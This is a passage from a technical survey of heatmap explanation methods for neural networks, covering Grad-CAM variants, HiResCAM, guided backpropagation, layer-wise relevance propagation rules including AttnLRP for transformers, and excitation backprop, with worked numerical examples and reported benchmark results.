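To see the effect, suppose the example network's class score is now 2 × A − 2 × B in region 1, and region 2 has no influence. The score is 14. The derivatives for channel A are 2 in region 1 and 0 in region 2, which average to 1. Those for channel B are −2 and 0, which average to −1. The weights are therefore still (1, −1), and the map is still (7, 1). Region 2 gets a positive value even though nothing in it can affect the score.

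In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed leaving out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative and adds up the channels. In the altered example it gives the correct values, (14, 0). They proved that for any convolutional network with a single fully connected layer at the end, the HiResCAM values add up to the class score, apart from a constant. There is no such proof for networks with several fully connected layers at the end. On ordinary photographs, they found that Grad-CAM often produced bigger and rounder patches than HiResCAM. In one case Grad-CAM's map suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the picture.

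In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested how much this matters in a trained network. They trained a network similar to VGG-16, but fixed at zero all the weights leading out of the lower nine rows of its last feature maps, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 71.5 per cent without the restriction. They then made test images with two animals of the same species, one above those 54 rows and one within them.

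Any heat in the dead zone is an error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this error by dividing the norm of the map's lower part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM scored about 22 per cent and HiResCAM exactly 0. A uniformly bright map would score 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM did concentrate on the visible animal, but its map still visibly highlighted the hidden one.

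HiResCAM's map was also inaccurate in the test. It was blank over the lower 61 per cent of the image, well beyond the dead zone, even though some of the pixels in the blank area did influence the score. This happened because each cell of the last layer depends on a patch of pixels much wider than the area the cell covers when the map is enlarged. Removing the averaging corrects the cell values but not the error introduced by enlarging the map.

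Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues place HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on one scale. They arrange the derivatives in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then use singular value decomposition to split the table into simple patterns and keep only the strongest. Keeping all the patterns gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM corresponds to a single pattern that is forced to be uniform across the image, which suits an object that fills the frame but dilutes the signal from a small lesion.

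### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, criticised the averaging for a different reason. When a picture contains several dogs, Grad-CAM may highlight only some of them, and for a single animal it may cover only part of the body. Their example has three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which an object part activates 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. If the derivative is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Parts that cover less area therefore appear fainter in the map, even though the network detected them just as clearly.

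Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives. In the toy case, the new coefficients give all three feature maps the same weight. In a real network, the coefficients come from second and third derivatives, which take little computation once the score is passed through an exponential function.

Dropping the negative derivatives can exaggerate a region's importance, as it does in the example network. Channel B only counts against the class, so its weight becomes zero and the map is proportional to channel A's feature map, (7, 4). Region 2 looks more than half as important as region 1, although region 2 actually contributed 1 and region 1 contributed 7. The method also keeps a single weight per channel, and in the test with the dead zone it scored about 29 per cent, worse than Grad-CAM.

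### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined the Grad-CAM map with guided backpropagation, which passes a signal back through the network to the pixels. At each ReLU, it keeps the signal only where the ReLU's forward input is positive, as the gradient does, and the signal itself is positive, as deconvolution does. According to *Striving for Simplicity*, guided backpropagation works equally well with or without the records of max-pooling positions that deconvolution depends on, and its pictures are cleaner than deconvolution's.

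These pictures show crisp edges and textures but differ little between classes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same image for "tiger cat" as for "boxer", with both animals visible. Draelos and Carin, citing earlier work, explain that the rule at the ReLUs makes the backward pass partly reconstruct the input.

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps pixel by pixel. In the photograph, this removes the dog from the "tiger cat" heatmap and leaves the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. In the example network, guided backpropagation gives (2, 1, 2, 1), because it blocks the negative signal to channel B in both regions. Multiplying this by the Grad-CAM heatmap, (7, 7, 1, 1), gives (14, 7, 2, 1).

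The fourth pixel has a positive value in this result even though brightening it lowers the score. Grad-CAM determined which regions stand out, but the detail within each region came from guided backpropagation alone. Visible stripes are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise the cat, since they might appear only because the cat's region contains strong edges.

### The human studies of 2016

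Selvaraju and colleagues tested their pictures on workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first study they used photographs containing objects of exactly two categories and made a separate picture for each category. They asked 43 workers which of the two categories each picture showed, and collected nine answers per picture. The workers were right in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so guided backpropagation gave the workers no useful information about the class, and Guided Grad-CAM helped only moderately. Deconvolution produces rougher-looking pictures than guided backpropagation, but the workers did better with it, at 53.33 per cent.

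The second study tested whether pictures help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on the dataset (mean average precision 79.09 against 69.20), and the researchers used only images for which both networks gave the same correct answer. They showed 54 workers a picture from each network, without saying which was which, and asked how reliable the networks seemed compared with each other. Scores ran from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

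Workers thus preferred the better network in both conditions, and most of the effect was present without Grad-CAM. The reason for the preference is unclear from the ratings. VGG-16 may have just produced tidier pictures, and tidiness happened to go with accuracy in this pair. A study of two networks cannot rule this out.

### Doctors and nurses

The same paper contains a well-known practical use of a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, already trained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on the test images.

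Grad-CAM maps for a network that classified people as doctors or nurses highlighted their faces and hair. The network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, which suggested that it had learned to use gender. The researchers then found that 78 per cent of the doctor images in the training data showed men and 93 per cent of the nurse images showed women. They added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, its maps highlighted a white coat and stethoscope for a doctor, and short sleeves for a nurse.

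Heatmaps from a handful of images raised the suspicion of bias, but heat on a face does not identify which property of the face matters. It might have been age, expression or a surgical cap. The pattern of errors pointed to gender, the count confirmed that the data were skewed, and the retraining showed that correcting the skew helped.

### Two classes, one map

A heatmap is class-discriminative if it changes when the target class changes. Selvaraju and colleagues claimed this property for Grad-CAM, and their photograph of a cat and a dog supports the claim, but the two animals stand in different places. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested photographs with a single label, where the competing classes are often candidate labels for the same object. For each image, they made maps for the network's two highest-scoring classes and measured how far the brightest 5 per cent of pixels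 overlapped. They did this for five methods of the CAM family on four convolutional networks and two datasets. Most of the methods did not keep the typical overlap below one half.

Some of this overlap is legitimate. If a network gives two terrier breeds similar scores, the evidence for both is on the dog, and a map with one number per place cannot show that the ears count more for one breed than for the other. But Williamson and colleagues also report strong overlap for unrelated classes, which is harder to justify. To reduce it, they find the classes the network most often confuses with the target, average those classes' gradients, and subtract from the target's gradient the component that points in the same direction as the average. For a tiger shark, this should remove the marine features it shares with a great white shark. The resulting maps overlapped less, and covering their brightest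 areas lowered the network's confidence about as much as it did with the other methods' maps.

The rescaling in the last step of Grad-CAM also makes the map ambiguous, because weak and strong evidence appear equally bright. A clear map for a class therefore doesn't show that the network assigns that class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the cat and dog photograph imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to less than one in a quadrillion, yet the map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, which they count as robustness.

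### Vision transformers

Many current image models are vision transformers, for which Grad-CAM has no single definition. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Attention then mixes information between the tokens in each layer. The standard design adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, and computes the class scores from that token alone.

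The usual adaptation treats each position in the list as a channel. It discards the class token, arranges the patch tokens in a grid, and proceeds as before. After the final layer, only the class token affects the scores, so the derivatives for all patch tokens are zero and the map is blank. Grad-CAM therefore has to use activations from an earlier point, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token.

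Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the other choices in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. One can use tokens from several points within each layer, or attention values instead, and compute the weights from the patch tokens or the class token. For ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, these choices give well over 100 plausible maps. Wall and colleagues drew many of them for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the maps that highlighted the dog.

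Researchers rarely report which version they used. Among 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, Wall and colleagues found 26 that justified the adaptation or cited a work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Without these details, readers can't reproduce a heatmap or rule out that the researchers picked the best-looking of many.

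Even when the procedure is fixed, results depend on the architecture. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 heatmap methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within the box around the object for 98 per cent of images on the convolutional ResNet-50 and 93 per cent on ViT-B/16. On the larger of two EfficientViT models, which use a form of attention that needs less computation, it did so for 55 per cent, slightly less often than a random point would. Grad-CAM++ failed even on ViT-B/16, where its brightest point fell within the box for 49 per cent of images.

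Swin, a transformer with attention restricted to small windows, scored 100 per cent. It has no class token, and as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, it computes its class scores from the spatial average of its last layer, as CAM requires. But a suitable grid is not enough, because Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT, whose last layer has the same 7 by 7 grid as Swin's. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's activity was spread much more evenly over the grid, and they attribute the failure to attention that lets every cell draw on the whole image. Grad-CAM lays a feature map over a photograph on the assumption that a cell's position shows where its information came from, and with such attention it no longer does.

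## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing a score among the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the pixels of the input image. Like the gradient, and unlike Grad-CAM, it goes all the way back to the pixels, but it passes back shares of the score instead of derivatives. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, which is positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it.

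### Conservation

The backward pass starts by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the class score, before softmax. Each neuron k then divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed into it. If Rⱼ←ₖ is the share that goes from neuron k to neuron j, the shares must satisfy two conditions:

Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ  and  Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ

Under the first, a neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it has. Under the second, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above. The relevance in every layer therefore adds up to the class score. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electric current, which divides at each junction without loss.

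Conservation alone does not determine the heatmap. In the example network, any four numbers that add up to 8 would satisfy it, including 2 for every pixel. Bach and colleagues give another counterexample, dividing a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign, so the heatmap cannot show that some inputs support the class while others count against it. A useful rule must therefore also reflect what each neuron contributed on the forward pass.

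### The basic rule, worked by hand

The simplest such rule, now known as LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions of its inputs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ,  with zₖ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and their product is j's contribution to k.

In the example network the class score is 7 + 4 − 0 − 3 = 8, so these four terms are the relevances of the four feature-map cells. One more step takes them to the pixels:

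| Cell | Relevance | Contributions of left and right pixel | Relevance passed to left and right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, region 1 | 7 | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| Channel A, region 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Channel B, region 1 | 0 | −3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Channel B, region 2 | −3 | −1 and 4 | 1 and −4 |

Adding up the relevance each pixel receives gives (6, 1, 3, −2), which sums to 8. The fourth pixel supplies 2 units of evidence through channel A but 4 units of counter-evidence through channel B, so on balance it counts against the class. The third pixel gains 1 unit because it lowers channel B's activation.

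### Gradient times input, and the effect of biases

These are the same four numbers that came from multiplying each pixel by its derivative. The match follows from the rule. An active ReLU neuron without a bias outputs its weighted sum, so zₖ = aₖ and the rule becomes

Rⱼ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ (Rₖ / aₖ)

The ratio of relevance to activation is 1 at the output. In each lower layer, an active neuron's ratio is the weighted sum of the ratios in the layer above. Backpropagation computes derivatives by the same recursion, so the ratio is the derivative of the class score with respect to the neuron, and relevance is activation times derivative. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats LRP-0 applied to a whole ReLU network as identical to gradient times input.

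Most real networks have biases, and these take part of the relevance. Bach and colleagues show that a neuron with bias bₖ passes on the fraction 1 − bₖ/zₖ of its relevance, where zₖ now includes the bias. If channel A had a bias of 1, its feature map would be (8, 5) and the class score would be 10, but the pixels would still receive (6, 1, 3, −2), which sums to 8. The other 2 units would go to the bias. With a bias of −1, the score would be 6, and the pixels' total would exceed it by 2. Bach and colleagues allow the difference to be spread over the neuron's inputs. This makes the total equal the score again, but it assigns the inputs relevance that does not depend on them.

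### What makes this a car?

LRP is meant to show what makes an image a car at all, which the plain gradient does not show. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a scooter. The gradient is large over parts of the empty street because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, whereas LRP assigns its relevance to the scooter.

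A pixel's relevance does not predict how the score would change if the pixel were missing. Setting the first pixel of the example network to zero switches on channel B in region 1, and the score falls from 8 to 0, although the pixel's relevance is only 6. The fourth pixel has a relevance of −2, but setting it to zero raises the score by only 1. LRP-0 also gives no relevance to any pixel whose value is zero, however much the score depends on that pixel being zero, so a black cat on a white sofa gets no relevance if black is coded as zero.

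### Noise, and the rules that reduce it

In deep networks, LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy because gradients are noisy. The gradient of a deep ReLU network can change abruptly between nearly identical images, a problem known as gradient shattering. Montavon and colleagues show the discontinuity in a small network that computes the larger of two inputs. For the inputs (3.01, 3), gradient times input assigns relevances of (3.01, 0). For (3, 3.01), it assigns (0, 3.01), so a tiny change moves all the relevance from the first input to the second. A rule that follows only positive contributions assigns about 1.5 to each input in both cases.

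Three further rules trade some of LRP-0's exactness for stability. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

The constant ε matters most where large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9. These sum to 0.1, so LRP-0 passes down 100 and −99. With ε = 0.9, the shares shrink to 10 and −9.9, and the constant absorbs nine tenths of the neuron's relevance. The rule keeps both positive and negative evidence, but neurons with a weak net input drop out of the heatmap.

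The alpha-beta rule handles the two kinds of contribution separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ ( α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ ) Rₖ,  with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs pick out the positive and negative parts. (Bach and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1, with the opposite sign for β.) With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions. This is the z-plus rule, which excitation backprop also uses, with a probabilistic interpretation. With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule includes negative contributions but fixes how much negative relevance it assigns. At the output of the example network, it divides the score of 8 into 16 for channel A and −8 for channel B, although the channels' actual contributions were 11 and −3. The amount of negative relevance in such a heatmap therefore depends partly on the user's choice of α and β.

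The gamma rule replaces each weight w in LRP-0 with w + γw⁺, so a larger γ favours positive contributions more strongly. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and for non-negative activations it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows.

In the example network, different combinations of these rules produce the following heatmaps:

| Rule from score to channels | Rule from channels to pixels | Heatmap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
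| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | (6, 1, 3, −2) | 8 |
| LRP-0 | Epsilon, ε = 1 | (5.25, 0.88, 2.35, −1.40) | 7.08 |
| LRP-0 | Gamma, γ = 1 | (6, 1, 2.43, −1.43) | 8 |
| LRP-0 | z-plus | (6, 1, 2, −1) | 8 |
| z-plus | z-plus | (4.36, 0.73, 1.45, 1.45) | 8 |

With the z-plus rule in both layers, the fourth pixel changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it. Channel B receives no relevance at the first step, so the pixel's effect on B does not enter the calculation. With LRP-0 at the first step, channel B keeps its relevance of −3 and the fourth pixel stays negative.

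### The pixel layer

The z-plus and gamma rules assume that a layer's inputs are never negative. ReLU activations meet this condition, but pixels often do not, because many networks subtract the average colour first. For the pixel layer, Montavon and colleagues list a rule called zᴮ, which uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σᵢ(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

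A pixel's contribution is its distance above the minimum pixel value if its weight is positive, or below the maximum if its weight is negative, multiplied by the size of the weight. Suppose the example network's pixels range from 0 to 4. In region 2, the left pixel has the value 1 and a weight of −1 to channel B, so it contributes 3 × 1 = 3. The right pixel has the value 2 and a weight of 2, so it contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The left pixel therefore receives three sevenths of B's relevance, because it is dark and B's activation rises as that pixel darkens. Even a black pixel can receive relevance this way, whereas under LRP-0 it always receives none.

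Another option for the lowest layers is the flat rule, which spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. This shows which patch of the image fed into the neuron, but not which pixels in the patch mattered.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive these seemingly ad hoc rules from one principle. A first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation behind the gradient heatmap, has one term per input. If the function is zero at the reference point of the expansion, these terms divide up its value. But for a whole deep network, it is hard to find a reference point that is both close to the image and a plausible image itself.

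Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time instead. It treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, Rₖ = aₖcₖ, which makes the relevance a rescaled ReLU. Each choice of reference point then yields a rule. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues trace LRP-0 to a reference point at the origin, far from the actual activations, and attribute its noise to that distance. The epsilon and gamma rules correspond to reference points closer to the activations. The z-plus rule comes from reducing only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron's output reaches zero.

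The derivation assumes that cₖ is roughly constant, but cₖ varies with the activations. The justification for ignoring this variation is that two nested sums dilute its effect. The derivation therefore makes the rules plausible but does not prove that they divide the score correctly. The alpha-beta rule with β above zero has no such derivation.

### Different rules at different depths

Early work applied one rule to the whole network, but practitioners now usually change the rule with depth, for reasons Samek and colleagues set out. The top layers compute a fairly simple function and combine the evidence for and against a class, so LRP-0 or the epsilon rule can track positive and negative contributions there without much noise. The convolutional layers below stack many nonlinear steps, which makes the effect of each pixel hard to isolate. The gamma or alpha-beta rule gives steadier results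 in these layers by favouring positive contributions. At the pixels, practitioners use the zᴮ or flat rule. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses LRP to debug image classifiers, follows this pattern with epsilon near the output, gamma in the middle and zᴮ near the input.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested whether such a composite is better than a single rule. They measured what share of a heatmap's positive relevance fell within the box that annotators had drawn around the object. One network was VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The other was the shallower CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which one image often shows objects of several classes. For objects that cover at most a quarter of the image, the average shares were:

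| Method | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the pixels) | 31% | 40% |
| LRP-0 throughout | 24% | 24% |
| z-plus throughout | 16% | 31% |
| Guided backpropagation | 21% | 31% |
| Even spread over the image | 10% | 13% |

LRP-0 beats an even spread of relevance by a smaller margin on VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to gradient shattering in the deeper network. The z-plus rule does badly on PASCAL VOC because it tends to highlight every object, regardless of the class being explained. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, its maps for the two classes were hardly distinguishable, whereas the composite's maps separated the animals. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues used the flat rule in every convolutional layer, the result closely resembled a class activation map.

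Heatmaps score higher on the test when they highlight the object, which is appropriate only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more. This supports the assumption on average, but in any single image the network may have relied on the background, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower on the test.

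No combination of rules is best in every case. Samek and colleagues studied a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. They used the z-plus rule throughout the image-processing part, because it had worked better there than a composite in earlier experiments. They used the epsilon rule for the part that reads the question, and compared the three most relevant words in each question with the top three under gradient times input. For counting questions, the most frequent top words were "what", "how" and "many" under LRP, and "things", "objects" and "the" under gradient times input.

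One suggested approach for an unfamiliar ReLU network is to start with the z-plus rule in every hidden layer, then search over other rules if there is an objective measure of quality. Without such a measure, a user can keep changing rules until the heatmap looks right, which makes the freedom to choose a weakness.

### From pixels to regions

Relevance is a share of the score, so we can add it up over any group of pixels. A pixel's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its red, green and blue values, and a region's relevance is the sum over its pixels. In the example network, the regions get 7 and 1, the same totals as with Grad-CAM.

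Samek and colleagues describe how Lapuschkin and colleagues used this on PASCAL VOC to compare the relevance inside and outside the object's bounding box for each of 20 classes. Most of the relevance fell inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas, so the network partly recognised a sofa by the room around it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation can also filter relevance by following only the part that passes through one neuron or channel. In the example network, channel A accounts for (6, 1, 2, 2) and channel B for (0, 0, 1, −4). The third and fourth pixels look moderately important in the full heatmap, but the split shows that the fourth pixel's relevance is positive through channel A and negative through channel B. Concept relevance propagation, a later method, builds on this filtering.

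### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

The best-known finding made with LRP concerns a "bag of words" classifier, not a neural network. Bach and colleagues designed LRP for both. A bag of words classifier describes an image by statistics of many small patches and then classifies those statistics. LRP passes relevance from the score to the statistics, then to the patches, and then to the pixels in each patch.

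They first tried this on artificial pictures. They trained a classifier to tell whether a tile of 102 by 102 pixels contained a polygon, with circles as distractors, but never gave it the positions of the shapes. In the heatmap of a test picture, the areas near polygons were positive, those near circles weakly negative, and the empty background close to zero.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then used LRP to compare two classifiers on photographs from PASCAL VOC, as Montavon and colleagues recount. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, a patch-based model with a simpler structure and less training data. The two were about equally accurate on the class "horse", so their test results gave no reason to prefer either.

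In their heatmaps for the same horse photograph, the network's relevance followed the outline of the horse, while most of the Fisher vector model's relevance lay on a copyright tag. Many of the horse photographs in the collection carried this tag, in both the training and test sets, so relying on it improved the measured accuracy. Montavon and colleagues conclude that removing the tag from the test images would sharply reduce the Fisher vector model's accuracy without affecting the network's predictions.

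LRP was well suited to this case because a tag occupies a small, separate part of the picture, so a heatmap that highlights it leaves little doubt about what the model used. A highlighted face, as in the Grad-CAM study of doctors and nurses, could mean many things. A human still had to notice that the tag had nothing to do with horses.

### Why transformers break the older rules

LRP assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then applies a simple function to the sum. Transformers contain three operations that do not fit this description, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) addresses each in turn.

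Attention computes how much each token should draw on every other token, turns these numbers into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to mix the tokens' contents, called values. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so gradient times input counts their product twice. For f = a·v, it assigns a·v to each factor, for a total of 2f.

The softmax has a different problem, because each of its N outputs is 1/N even when all its inputs are zero. Part of every output therefore can't be attributed to any input, and dividing the whole output among the inputs can make the relevances explode.

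Normalisation layers rescale a token's numbers to a standard spread, so doubling all the numbers leaves the output practically unchanged, and the derivative in that direction is close to zero. With typical settings, a linear approximation therefore assigns more than 99 per cent of the relevance to a bias term, and almost none reaches the layers below.

Researchers at first worked around these operations. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rate the importance of attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass there, before reaching the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. It therefore treated the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, so that all relevance flows through the values rather than through the computation of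 the attention weights.

### What AttnLRP changed

AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well:

- **Products.** Each factor gets half the relevance, which restores conservation.
- **Softmax.** Input i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣⱼRⱼ), where sᵢ is the i-th output and the R's are the relevances of the outputs. A bias term keeps the rest. For inputs of 2 and 0, the outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1, the first input gets 0.24, the second gets nothing, and the bias absorbs 0.76.
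- **Normalisation.** Relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues adopt this from the earlier work and add a derivation from deep Taylor decomposition.

The linear layers keep the epsilon rule in language models, while vision transformers get the gamma rule because their heatmaps are noisier.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the result by replacing parts of the input with a neutral value, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant. With a good explanation, the model's output falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better:

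| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to attention | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same with the gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the vision transformer, almost all the improvement came from the gamma rule, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. These rules mattered more in the language models, most of all in Mixtral 8x7B, which has extra softmax steps that route each token to specialised subnetworks. When Mixtral answered questions about a text, the token with the highest AttnLRP score lay in the correct answer 96 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with attention weights treated as constant. For Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the figures were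 94 and 91 per cent.

Splitting relevance equally at a product doesn't always work best either. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, also multiply two signals, one of which gates the other. Samek and colleagues report that on common LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the gated signal worked clearly better than splitting it equally. Treating attention weights as constants applies the same rule to transformers, where it came second.

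The backward pass also assigns a relevance to every neuron it passes through. The small language model Phi-1.5 completes the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and for this prompt AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified another, which LRP had linked to sweets. The model then wrote that ice bears live in a candy store. Because both neurons were changed at once, the result shows that the pair can steer the output, but not how much the first neuron contributed to "Arctic".

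In its memory-saving form, LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Methods that remove tokens one at a time need a forward pass for every token, so they slow down more as the text gets longer.

### Work since 2025

Later papers address the relevance lost in earlier versions of LRP and the work of writing its rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early transformer implementations applied LRP to the attention blocks but not to the feed-forward blocks between them. The paper's method passes relevance unchanged through the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks.

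*Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that earlier LRP methods lose relevance at a transformer's input because they ignore positional encoding. A transformer has no built-in representation of token order, so it receives information about each token's position along with its content. Ignoring this information violates conservation and discards the evidence carried by a token's position.

So far, someone has had to design and program a rule for every new layer type. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that standard software records to compute gradients. It handles an operation once relevance has arrived from everything that used the operation's output. If a value is missing, it passes on a placeholder, called a "promise", and records the steps needed to complete the calculation later. The method makes LRP easier to apply to a new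 architecture, but someone still has to choose a sensible rule for each elementary operation.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) extends the method from images and text to forecasting. It computes AttnLRP as a modified gradient times the input, in a single backward pass, and averages the absolute relevance of each input variable over many examples. Each relevance explains one prediction, but the average describes the model's general behaviour. The paper uses this average as a substitute for the average squared derivative. The two can rank variables differently because relevance also depends on the size of the input. If a variable is recorded in metres instead of kilometres and the model compensates for the units, its relevance stays the same but its derivative is a thousand times smaller.

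## Excitation backprop: following the positive connections downward

Excitation backprop produces a heatmap from a random walk that starts at a class's output unit and moves down through the network one layer at a time. The walk follows only positive weights and favours strongly active neurons. A neuron's value in the heatmap is the probability that the walk passes through it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues designed the method mainly to locate objects using classifiers trained only on labels (*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, 2016). The calculation is the same as the z-plus rule in layer-wise relevance propagation, but the probabilistic interpretation led to a contrastive version that restores some of the negative evidence the z-plus rule discards.

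### The random walk

The idea comes from Selective Tuning, a model of human visual attention in which the neurons of each layer compete and only the winners pass the signal down. That model produces a map of ones and zeros. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed winner with a random draw, which gives graded values. When the walk is at neuron k, it moves to one of the neurons that feed into k, and the probability of moving to neuron j is

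P(j | k) = aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight from j to k if that weight is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's marginal winning probability (MWP) is its overall chance of a visit:

P(j) = Σₖ P(j | k) P(k)

This formula gives the exact probabilities layer by layer from the top, so there is no need to simulate the walk. The starting distribution usually puts all the probability on one class, but it can spread it over several.

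The method makes two assumptions about neurons. The first is that their responses are never negative, which holds after a ReLU. If responses could be negative, some of the "probabilities" could be too, and a negative weight would not always lower the response of the neuron above. For activation functions such as tanh, whose lower limit is negative, Zhang and colleagues suggest shifting the activations so that this limit becomes zero. The second assumption is that a neuron responds more strongly the more clearly its feature is present, which justifies using its activation as a measure of evidence.

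In the example network, the walk starts at the class score. Channel B has a negative weight there, so the walk can only move to channel A, with probability 7/11 for region 1 and 4/11 for region 2. Five steps then take it down a layer, shown here for region 1:

1. Set the layer's negative weights to zero.
2. Run the lower layer's activations forward through the remaining weights, which gives each upper neuron's total positive input. This is 7 for channel A and 2 for channel B.
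3. Divide each upper neuron's MWP by its total. Channel A gets 1/11, and channel B gets 0 because the walk never reaches it.
4. Send these quotients backward through the same weights, 2/11 to the left pixel and 1/11 to the right.
5. Multiply by the lower layer's activations. The left pixel has the value 3 and ends up with 6/11, and the right pixel has the value 1 and ends up with 1/11.

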